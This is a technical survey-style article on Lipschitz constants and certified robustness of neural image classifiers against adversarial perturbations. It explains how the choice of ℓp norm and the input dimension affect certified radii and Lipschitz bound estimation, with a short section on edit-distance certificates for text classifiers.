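# Norm Choice and Input Dimension in Lipschitz-Based Robustness Arguments

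## Lipschitz constants, margins and certified radii

Neural networks that classify images can change their answer when someone alters the image by an amount too small to see. Two research groups independently described these altered images, called adversarial examples, in 2013 and 2014, and researchers have since looked for networks that can be proven to resist them. One family of proofs uses the Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If a network's scores change slowly and the highest score is well above the second highest, no small change to the input can change the network's answer.

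This argument is appealing because it needs only a single run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. Exact verification of an ordinary network is NP-complete. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of a model over many noisy copies of the input, needs many runs and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. But the Lipschitz argument depends on how the size of a change to the input is measured, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that.

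### Three ways to measure a change

A computer stores a 32 by 32 colour image as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels. That count is the input dimension, d. The raw values run from 0 to 255, and it is usual to rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255. A change to the image is then a list δ of 3,072 numbers, and its ℓp norm, for any p of at least 1, is

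$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 1, the ℓp norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. With p = 2, it is the Euclidean norm, or ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, the largest change dominates and the norm approaches the max norm, ℓ∞, which is the largest absolute change to any coordinate.

Raising all 3,072 values by two steps brightens the image too faintly for anyone to notice. In the table, this change appears beside one that moves a single colour value of one pixel by 111 steps, leaving one off-coloured dot.

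| Change to the image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values by 2/255 | 24.1 | 0.435 | 0.0078 |
| One value by 111/255 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.435 |

The two changes are the same size in the Euclidean norm, but the dot is about 55 times larger than the brightening in the max norm and about 55 times smaller in ℓ1.

All the inputs within distance ε of an image form a ball around it, and the shape of the ball depends on the norm. With two coordinates, the Euclidean ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the ℓ1 ball is a square standing on one corner. With three, they are a round ball, a cube and an octahedron. For the same ε, the ℓ1 ball sits inside the Euclidean ball, which sits inside the ℓ∞ ball, and all three touch at the points where only one coordinate has changed. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where every coordinate has changed by the full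 ε, lie outside the other two balls. With d coordinates, each corner is at a Euclidean distance of √d · ε from the centre, which is 1.4ε for two coordinates and 55ε for 3,072. The faint brightening in the table is one of these corners, for ε = 2/255.

### From a margin to a radius

A classifier computes one score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest. Write f(x) for the whole list of scores at input x. The Lipschitz constant of f in the ℓp norm is the smallest L for which

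$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_p \le L\,\|x - x'\|_p$$

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. A function with a constant of at most 1 is 1-Lipschitz. The constant belongs to the function and the norms together. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, even allow one norm for the inputs and another for the outputs, and the same network will in general have a different constant for each choice. (For a single smooth score, the constant is the size of its steepest gradient in what mathematicians call the dual norm.)

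The logit margin m is the highest score minus the second highest. Together with L it yields a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change:

$$\text{radius} = \frac{c\,m}{L}, \qquad c = \frac{2^{1/p}}{2}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) gave the Euclidean case in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove the version for any p in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. The proof is short. Let y be the predicted class at x, and suppose that some change δ brings another class j level with y or above it. Let a be the amount by which the score of y has fallen and b the amount by which the score of j has risen. The gap between the two scores was at least m and has now closed, so a + b ≥ m. No pair of numbers with that sum has a smaller ℓp norm than the even split a = b = m/2, and the norm of the even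 split is

$$\big(2\,(m/2)^p\big)^{1/p} = \frac{2^{1/p}}{2}\,m = c\,m.$$

If δ changes the prediction, the full list of scores moves by at least cm, because including the other classes cannot reduce the norm. The Lipschitz condition limits this movement to at most L‖δ‖p. So L‖δ‖p ≥ cm, and any δ with ‖δ‖p < cm/L does not change the prediction.

The factor c is 1 for ℓ1, √2/2 ≈ 0.707 for ℓ2 and 1/2 for ℓ∞. It is the norm of the smallest output change that closes a margin of 1, in which the top score falls by 1/2 and the runner-up rises by 1/2. Zhang and colleagues also note that no larger radius can be certified from L alone, since some function with that constant loses its margin at exactly that distance.

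If a network is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm and its two best scores on an image are 0.9 and 0.6, the margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.707 × 0.3 ≈ 0.212, or about 54/255. If the constant were 2, the radius would be half that. A different network that is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm, with the same two scores, has a radius of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or about 38/255. Radii in different norms are not on a common scale. The max-norm radius is the smaller number, but it allows every colour value to move by 38 steps at once, a change with a Euclidean length of about 8.3.

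The factor c takes several forms in the literature, which can mislead anyone comparing certificates. Brau and colleagues divide the margin by L · 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and Luo and colleagues divide it by L · 2^(1−1/p), but both give the same radius as above. The second form comes from a slightly different proof, in which the difference between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2^(1−1/p) · L. If a direct bound on that constant is available, the margin can be divided by it, without c. Tsuzuku and colleagues do this in their experiments, using the weights of the network's last layer. If L bounds the Lipschitz constant of each score separately, the same reasoning gives a factor of 1/2 for every input norm.

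### Reading a certificate

The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is usually unknown, but an upper bound is enough, because overestimating L only makes the certified radius smaller than it could be. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound that is easy to compute, but it is very loose for an ordinary network. For a network trained in the usual way, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that this bound was about 40 times the true constant, that the true constant was only 1.13 times the steepest slope near the image, and that a factor of 1.82 remained between that and the smallest adversarial change their attack could find. They estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients they found, so the factor of 40 is if anything too high. Still, nearly all the looseness came from multiplying the layers' bounds together. This is why most work in the area builds networks whose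 layers are 1-Lipschitz from the start and whose product bound stays tight.

Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it, because too small an L inflates the radius and makes the certificate false. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common routine for estimating a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. They also report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in the reference code for a well-known certified method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

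A large margin is not evidence of robustness unless L is known. Multiplying every score by 1,000 increases both the margin and the Lipschitz constant a thousandfold without changing the network's decisions. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on a photograph, but a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph, which requires a margin of only about 0.34.

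A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, it will make the same mistake on every image within the certified radius. The standard score therefore combines correctness and stability. Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It falls as the budget grows. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report a 1-Lipschitz network that classifies 85.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 73.2% at a Euclidean budget of 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. A larger version trained on additional, artificially generated images reached 81.7% at 36/255.

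Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that are safe, because a correct prediction may be stable well beyond the provable distance. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where the one used failed. The gap between the two bounds can be wide.

### The usual budgets

Most results on small images use one of five perturbation budgets. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. MNIST contains 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, so its input dimension d is 784.

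| Dataset | Norm | Budget ε | Largest allowed change, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 2 for every value at once |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 for every value at once |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 36/255 | 36 for a single value, or 0.65 for every value at once |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 25.5 for every value at once |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 76.5 for every value at once |

The MNIST budgets are much larger than the others, but nearly all MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, and a digit stays readable after a change of 0.3.

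These numbers are long-standing conventions. In 2018, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* by Wong, Metzen and colleagues used 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and reduced the provable error on MNIST from 5.8% to 3.1%. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues described all four max-norm budgets as common practice. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) uses the same four for networks that compress and reconstruct images, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still treats 2/255 and 8/255 as the CIFAR-10 settings. For Lipschitz methods in the Euclidean norm, Hu and colleagues describe 36/255 as the widely used radius.

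A network that does well at one of these budgets may not do well at another. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a single CIFAR-10 network in both norms. Its certified accuracy was 70.6% at a Euclidean budget of 36/255. It correctly classified 68.8% of the images under max-norm attacks of 2/255, but only 21.0% under attacks of 8/255. These max-norm figures are not certified, so a stronger attack could lower them. The weights and margins were the same throughout, and only the set of allowed changes differed. Converting a Euclidean radius to a max-norm radius can shrink it by a factor of √d, about 55 for these images, so it is important to know whether that loss reflects the network's actual robustness or only a limitation of the proof.

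## How the choice of norm sets the Lipschitz constant

A score that depends smoothly on its inputs has a gradient g at every point, which lists the score's slope along each input coordinate. A small step δ changes the score by about g · δ, the sum of each slope times the change in its coordinate. The Lipschitz constant is the largest such change per unit of step size, so it depends on which steps have size 1 under the chosen norm.

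In the max norm, every coordinate can move by 1 at the same time. The worst step moves each one in the direction that raises the score, so the score rises by the sum of the absolute slopes, ‖g‖₁. In the Euclidean norm, the worst step runs parallel to the gradient, and the score rises by ‖g‖₂. In the ℓ1 norm, the coordinates' movements can total at most 1, so the worst step moves only the coordinate with the steepest slope, and the score rises by ‖g‖∞. Each of these rises is the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and by Hölder's inequality, |g · δ| ≤ ‖g‖q ‖δ‖p, no step of size 1 can raise the score by more.

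The same bound holds for steps of any length. Moving in a straight line from x to x′ and adding up the changes along the way gives

$$|f(x') - f(x)| = \Big|\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)\cdot (x'-x)\,dt\Big| \le \sup_z \|\nabla f(z)\|_q \,\|x'-x\|_p .$$

The smallest valid Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient, L = sup‖∇f‖q. No smaller number works, because a short step in the worst direction from the steepest point changes the score at that rate. *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) starts from this formula. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and has a kink at zero. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves for general ℓp norms that its constant is the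 largest dual norm among the gradients of those pieces.

For a linear score w · x + b, the gradient is w everywhere, and the dual norm gives an exact distance. A step that reaches the hyperplane where the score is zero must change the score by its full value, and a step δ can change it by at most ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p. Hence

$$\text{distance in } \ell_p = \frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q},$$

and the worst step, scaled to this length, lands exactly on the hyperplane. If the score is the difference between two logits, the hyperplane is the boundary between two classes.

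Take w = (3, 4) and a point whose score is 1.4.

| Norm for the input change | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | Shortest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 (ℓ2) | 0.28 | (−0.168, −0.224) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 (ℓ1) | 0.20 | (−0.2, −0.2) |
| ℓ1 | 4 (ℓ∞) | 0.35 | (0, −0.35) |

Here the max-norm constant is 1.4 times the Euclidean one, which is close to √2, the largest ratio possible with two coordinates. With d coordinates, the ratio ranges from 1, when only one slope is nonzero, to √d, when all the slopes have the same size.

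### From one score to a whole layer

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and its Lipschitz constant, or gain, is the largest ratio of ‖Wδ‖ to ‖δ‖ over nonzero δ. In the Euclidean norm, the gain is the largest singular value of W. In the max norm, a perturbation of size 1 changes each output by at most the sum of the absolute entries in the corresponding row of W, so the gain is the largest of these row sums. In the ℓ1 norm, it is the largest column sum of absolute entries. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in all three norms, so the product of the linear layers' gains is an upper bound on the network's constant.

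This product can be much looser in the max norm than in the Euclidean norm, as a two-by-two example shows:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 0 \\ 0 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

W multiplies the Euclidean length of every vector by 5, and the absolute values in each of its rows sum to 7. Two layers that each apply W multiply every vector by 25. The Euclidean product, 5 × 5, matches this exactly, but the max-norm product, 7 × 7 = 49, is almost twice the true value. In the max norm, (1, 1) is a worst-case input change for the first layer, which maps it to (7, 1). The second layer can't stretch that vector by the full factor of 7, because its coordinates aren't equally large.

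The error grows quickly with width and depth. Suppose a network has eight layers of 64 units, with weights of 1/8 or −1/8 arranged so that each layer preserves Euclidean length. The absolute values in each row sum to 8, so the product of the eight gains is about 16.8 million. But the network is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, so its max-norm constant is at most √64 = 8. Designers can prevent this growth by holding every row's absolute sum to 1 during training, but doing so limits what the network can express.

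Some gains are hard to compute even for a single matrix. A mixed norm measures the input change in one norm and the output change in another. If the input ball has corners, the largest output occurs at one of them. The ℓ1 ball has only 2d corners, so checking them all is easy, but the max-norm (ℓ∞) ball has 2^d. The gain is also easy to compute when the output is measured in the max norm, because each row can be treated separately. Alon and Naor showed in 2004 that the gain from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 is hard to approximate beyond some fixed accuracy, by relating it to the problem of splitting a graph in two so as to cut as many edges as possible.

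*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) collects the known limits on approximating these gains. Efficient algorithms can approximate the gain from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 within a factor of Grothendieck's constant, which is below 1.783. Raghavendra and Steurer showed in 2009 that doing better is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture, a statement about how hard certain constraint problems are to approximate, holds. For the gain from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, efficient algorithms can come within a factor of √(π/2), about 1.253, and doing better is NP-hard. If the output norm lies strictly between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, no efficient algorithm is expected to come within any constant factor.

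### Bounding the constant of a trained network

These matrix norms matter because the gradient of a network is itself a product of matrices. For a network with a single output and weight matrices W₁ to Wₘ,

$$\nabla f(x) = W_1^{\top} D_1 W_2^{\top} D_2 \cdots D_{m-1} W_m^{\top},$$

where each D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of one layer's activations. A ReLU unit has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The max-norm constant is the largest possible ℓ1 norm of this gradient. Since the ℓ1 norm of a vector is its largest dot product with a list of plus and minus signs, finding the constant means choosing the signs and the slopes that together make one polynomial as large as possible.

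Most direct methods simplify the problem by letting every slope vary freely between 0 and 1, as though any combination of units could be on at once. Wang and colleagues call the result the formal global Lipschitz constant. It is never smaller than the true constant, but it can be larger. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its true constant is 1. Its formal constant is 2, the slope it would have if both units were on together, which never happens. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Jordan and Dimakis that approximating the true max-norm constant of a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard. The guarantees below apply to the formal constant.

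Latorre and colleagues bound the polynomial with linear programming, in a method called LiPopt. To prove that a number λ is at least as large as a polynomial p on a cube, where every variable lies between 0 and 1, it is enough to write λ − p as a sum of products of terms such as x and 1 − x, with nonnegative weights. For example, x + y − 2xy is never above 1 on the unit square, because

$$1 - (x + y - 2xy) = xy + (1-x)(1-y),$$

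and neither term on the right can be negative. Once the degree of the products is fixed, finding the weights that allow the smallest λ is a linear program. Raising the degree can only tighten the bound, which converges to the formal constant. There is no guarantee of how close it is at any particular degree, though, and the degree must be at least the number of weight layers.

The basic program grows steeply with the degree. For an MNIST network with 100 hidden units, it has about 1.5 million variables at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. Latorre and colleagues shrink the program by exploiting missing connections in the network. Their largest trained example had hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and they had removed 95% of its weights without losing accuracy. For the output that scores the digit 8, LiPopt gave an upper bound of 94.6 at degree 3 and 88.3 at degree 4. The steepest gradient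 among 50,000 sampled points gave a lower bound of 84.2, so the degree-4 bound was at most 5% above the true constant. Multiplying the layers' gains gave an upper bound of 691.5.

LiPopt does much worse on dense networks. Wang and colleagues could not run it on those with more than one hidden layer, and they estimated that running it at degree 3 would take at least 200 hours even with one hidden layer of eight units.

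Their own tool, GeoLIP, uses semidefinite programming, a form of matrix optimization that can be solved in polynomial time. With one hidden layer, the formal constant is the maximum of a sum of products, each multiplying a sign (1 or −1) by an on/off slope. GeoLIP rewrites the slopes as signs too, then replaces each sign with a unit vector that can point in any direction and each product with a dot product. Allowing more choices cannot lower the maximum, so the result is an upper bound. Grothendieck's inequality guarantees that this bound is less than 1.783 times the formal constant, whatever the width of the network or the number of inputs. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had used essentially the same program in 2018 without this guarantee. For the Euclidean version, the guaranteed factor is 1.253.

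Deeper networks need a different formulation. For each ReLU unit, the change in its output lies between zero and the change in its input, which can be written as a quadratic inequality. A similar inequality for each input coordinate limits its change to 1. GeoLIP combines all these inequalities using nonnegative multipliers, chosen to prove the smallest possible bound. Wang and colleagues do not know whether any fixed approximation factor holds for networks with more than one hidden layer.

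*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to networks that use MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs. Sorting moves values between positions, so the inequality for a single ReLU unit no longer applies. MaxMin can be rewritten in terms of ReLU, but this gives a Euclidean Lipschitz bound of √2 when the true constant is 1. The new inequalities use the facts that sorting preserves the sum of each pair and does not increase Euclidean distances.

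The table compares the resulting bounds on MNIST networks, again for the digit 8. The ReLU results are from Wang and colleagues and the MaxMin results from Pauli and colleagues. The fourth column lists a semidefinite bound on the Euclidean constant multiplied by √784 = 28, which is also a valid max-norm bound.

| Network | Sampled lower bound | Direct max-norm bound | Euclidean bound × 28 | Product of layer gains |
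|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 2 layers, 256 hidden units | 307 | 425 | 521 | 2,697 |
| ReLU, 8 layers, 64 units each | 1,131 | 8,327 | not reported | 82 million |
| MaxMin, 2 layers, 128 hidden units | 668 | 1,059 | 1,984 | 4,889 |
| MaxMin, 8 layers, 256 units each | 1,845 | 9,256 | 17,978 | 1.1 billion |
| MaxMin, 18 layers, 128 units each | 686 | 196,890 | 679,590 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The direct bound is the tightest in every row. In the deep networks, it is smaller than the product by a very large factor. It improves on the converted Euclidean bound by much less, a factor of 1.2 to 3.5. Even after multiplying by √d, a good Euclidean bound is far tighter in these networks than a product of max-norm gains. The norm also affects how loose the product is. For the 256-unit ReLU network, the product is 6.3 times GeoLIP's bound in the max norm but only 1.9 times the corresponding bound in the Euclidean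 norm.

With 18 layers, the direct bound is 287 times the sampled lower bound. The true constant could be anywhere between them, because random sampling can easily miss the steepest part of a deep network.

Training has to keep the Lipschitz constant small, because a tight estimate does not make a network robust. If every score of the 256-unit network had a constant of 425, certifying a prediction at the usual MNIST budget of 0.1 would require a logit margin of 85. Even if the true constant were as low as the sampled 307, the required margin would be 61.

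Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, report bounds for a network with a much smaller constant. The network has 500 hidden units, and Raghunathan and colleagues had trained it on MNIST with a penalty on its semidefinite bound. Chen and colleagues tie each unit's slope u to its input z instead of letting the slopes vary freely. They require u(u − 1) = 0, so that u is either 0 or 1, and (u − ½)z ≥ 0, so that u is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. These constraints rule out combinations of slopes that no network input can produce, so the target becomes the true constant instead of the formal one. Chen and colleagues still have to relax the problem to solve it.

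Their bound for one output was 14.6, compared with 17.9 from a simpler relaxation of the same problem and a sampled lower bound of 9.7. Their bound took more than four times as long to compute as the simpler one, and LiPopt ran out of memory. They then bounded the Lipschitz constant of the difference between each pair of scores over a box containing every possible MNIST image, so that one set of constants would cover the whole test set. With these constants, they proved that the predictions on 67.6% of the test images cannot change at a max-norm budget of 0.1, slightly more than the 65% that Raghunathan and colleagues had certified for the same network.

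Restricting the inputs to a small ball around one image can also lower the constant, because many ReLU units stay on or stay off within the ball, which fixes their slopes. The certificate then holds only inside that ball, and computing a separate constant for every image takes a lot of computation.

More recent work has concentrated on scaling up Euclidean estimation. In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) process a network one layer at a time and handle convolutions and pooling, but only in the Euclidean norm. The local estimates in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) build on the same Euclidean program, LipSDP. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes severe scalability problems with LipSDP on deep, wide networks.

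Fewer later methods cover the max norm. The piecewise-linear method from 2025 gives exact constants in any ℓp norm after dividing the relevant region into linear pieces, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with network size. *HiQ-Lip* (2025), which splits the estimation between quantum and classical computing, still uses GeoLIP and LiPopt as its state-of-the-art baselines. Other exact methods, including the integer programming and branch-and-bound searches listed in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), take exponential time in the worst case.

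### A constant for edits to text

A Lipschitz constant can be defined for any distance between inputs, not only an ℓp norm. Text has no natural ℓp norm because sentences differ in length and characters can't be changed by fractional amounts. The usual measure is the Levenshtein or edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a convolutional text classifier with respect to this distance.

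Their classifier turns each character into a vector, runs filters along the sequence, adds up the results over all positions and computes the class scores. After the first step, the sequence contains real-valued vectors and edit distance no longer applies. Abad Rocamora and colleagues replace it with a version in which inserting or deleting a vector a costs ‖a‖p and replacing a with b costs ‖a − b‖p. They can then bound each layer's gain and multiply:

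$$|\text{change in margin}| \le \|w_y - w_j\|_q \cdot \prod_i M(K^{(i)}) \cdot M(E) \cdot (\text{number of edits}).$$

M(E) is the largest change that a single edit can make to the sequence of character vectors. M(K) is the gain of a filter, which is the sum of the gains at its positions because a changed vector passes under each position in turn. The last layer contributes a dual norm, as a linear score does for images. Here w_y and w_j are the weights for the two classes, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Dividing the margin by the whole constant and rounding down gives the number of edits that provably cannot change the prediction.

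The Lipschitz constant has to be small for certification to be useful. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, a classifier trained in the usual way was 87.2% accurate with p = 2 but had a constant of 129 and no certified predictions. Dividing each layer by its own gain made the classifier 1-Lipschitz and allowed it to certify 7.2% of the sentences against one edit, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 66.6%, not far above the 55.7% from always giving the same answer.

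Results were better on AG-News, which involves sorting news items by topic. The 1-Lipschitz classifier was 74.8% accurate, with certified accuracy of 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. Testing every possible single edit showed that 62.1% of the items were classified correctly and stayed so under any such edit, so the Lipschitz bound failed to certify more than a third of them. But the exhaustive test took 29 seconds per item, while the Lipschitz bound took about 0.01 seconds. Interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, certified only 29.1% and took longer than the exhaustive test. It had to run the early layers on every edited version of the text, and there could be more than 85,000 versions.

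Even when edit distance measures the input, the choice of norm between the layers still matters. On AG-News, p = 2 gave the highest certified accuracy for one edit, 38.8% compared with 32.3% for p = ∞. On IMDB film reviews, which are longer, p = ∞ gave 31.4% and p = 2 only 8.7%. All these classifiers had a single convolutional layer. The method does not yet extend to transformers, because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant and their tokenizers group characters into larger units before the network receives them.

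## Converting a Euclidean guarantee into a max-norm guarantee

The most accurate Lipschitz networks for images come with Euclidean certificates. To restate such a certificate in the max norm, take the largest cube that fits inside the Euclidean ball. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, then

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2} = \sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon,$$

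with equality at the corners of the cube, where every coordinate changes by the full ε. The cube therefore fits inside a ball of radius r as long as ε is at most r/√d, and that is the converted radius.

The Euclidean radius alone can't guarantee robustness on a cube larger than the one that just fits inside the ball. The corners of any larger cube stick out of the ball, and some classifiers with exactly this Euclidean radius change their answer there. A linear classifier whose weights all have the same size does this, because its boundary touches the ball at a corner of the cube that just fits inside.

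The dual norms of the gradient, ℓ1 for the max norm and ℓ2 for the Euclidean norm, give the same factor. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the absolute slopes and a list of d ones gives

$$\|g\|_1 = \sum_i |g_i|\cdot 1 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2 .$$

The max-norm Lipschitz constant is at most √d times the Euclidean one, so the same margin may certify a max-norm radius √d times smaller than the Euclidean radius. Dividing by √d also converts the Euclidean radius from randomized smoothing into a max-norm radius, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) states that this conversion gives state-of-the-art max-norm certificates.

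With several class scores, converting the Euclidean radius to the max norm gives a larger radius than converting the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the list of scores is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. Its Euclidean radius is m/√2, which converts to a max-norm radius of m/√(2d). If we convert the constant instead, the list has a max-norm constant of at most √d, and the max-norm formula gives m/(2√d), which is smaller by a factor of √2. The difference arises because the max-norm formula allows the top score and its rival to both move by the full Euclidean limit at once, which the Euclidean bound rules out.

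Any improvement to the Euclidean radius improves the converted max-norm radius by the same factor. In *Improved deterministic $l_2$ robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) stopped requiring the rows of the last weight matrix to be at right angles to each other. They kept each row at length 1 and divided the gap between two scores by the length of the difference between their two rows. On CIFAR-100, this raised one network's certified accuracy by 4.71 percentage points at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. The same gain applies at the corresponding max-norm radius, which is still √d times smaller.

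| Dataset | d | √d | Max-norm radius from Euclidean 36/255 | Euclidean radius needed for max-norm 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 1.29/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.65/255 | 1.74 |
| TinyImageNet (64 pixels) | 12,288 | 110.9 | 0.32/255 | 3.48 |
| ImageNet (224 pixels) | 150,528 | 388 | 0.09/255 | 12.2 |

For a square colour image, √d is √3 times the side length, so doubling the side length halves the max-norm radius obtained from a given Euclidean radius. On MNIST, √d is smaller, at 28, but the usual perturbation budgets are larger, and certifying a max-norm radius of 0.3 this way would require a Euclidean radius of 8.4.

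A converted radius below 1/255 is nearly useless for ordinary image files. Two different files must differ by at least 1/255 in some colour value, so a max-norm ball of radius 0.65/255 contains no file except the original. The Euclidean radius behind this figure, 36/255, still covers all changes of 1/255 in as many as 36² = 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

### When the loss is real

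For a linear classifier with two classes, the dual norms give exact distances to the boundary, so the max-norm distance is smaller than the Euclidean distance by a factor of exactly ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient. If g has k nonzero entries of equal size, this factor is √k, which ranges from 1 for a single nonzero entry to √d when all d entries are nonzero.

Gradients with random entries have a ratio of ℓ1 norm to ℓ2 norm close to the maximum, √d. If the entries are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is √(2/π) · σ, or about 0.8σ. The ℓ1 norm is then about 0.8dσ and the ℓ2 norm about √d · σ, so the ratio is about 0.8√d.

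The table shows linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images, all with a Euclidean radius of 36/255. The converted max-norm certificate is 0.65/255 in every row.

| Gradient over the 3,072 values | Ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ | True max-norm radius |
|---|---|---|
| One nonzero entry | 1 | 36/255 |
| 30 equal entries | 5.5 | 6.6/255 |
| 1,024 equal entries, such as all the red values | 32 | 1.1/255 |
| Independent Gaussian entries | about 44 | about 0.81/255 |
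| 3,072 equal entries | 55.4 | 0.65/255 |

If the gradient is dense, the smaller radius mostly reflects a real loss of robustness in the max norm. With Gaussian entries, for example, even the best possible max-norm proof would give a radius only 1.25 times the converted one. But if the score depends on a single colour value, the classifier is equally robust in both norms, and the conversion understates its max-norm radius by the full factor of 55.

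The conversion can be even looser for a nonlinear network because the gradient varies across inputs. The Euclidean constant comes from the point where the gradient is longest, but the gradient there may be sparse. The gradient with the largest ℓ1 norm may occur elsewhere and have a smaller Euclidean length. A direct max-norm bound can be tighter for this reason, whereas the conversion assumes that the longest gradient is also perfectly dense. The density of gradients in trained networks has to be measured.

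### Current Euclidean networks in the max norm

LipNeXt, the 1-Lipschitz network by Hu and colleagues, has some of the highest Euclidean certified accuracies so far. It consists almost entirely of operations that preserve Euclidean length, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound of 1 without the usual looseness.

Each block of LipNeXt mixes the channels at every image position with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. An ordinary training step would leave these matrices no longer orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues instead update each one by multiplying it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. They approximate the exponential with the first few terms of its series, which keeps the multiplier very nearly orthogonal because the training steps are small. They remove the accumulated error once per pass through the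 data.

To combine information from neighbouring positions, the block shifts some of the channels by one position in each direction. Most image networks use convolutions for this, but Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves Euclidean length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

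LipNeXt adapts the overall layout of LiResNet, which *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced. An ordinary residual block computes x + F(x), where F contains several layers, and the usual bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of F. This bound can be far too high because F may partly cancel x. In LiResNet, F is a single convolution, so the whole block is linear and its constant can be computed directly. LiResNet was the first network with deterministic certificates on ImageNet, where it certified 35.0% of images at a radius of 36/255. Checking all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute.

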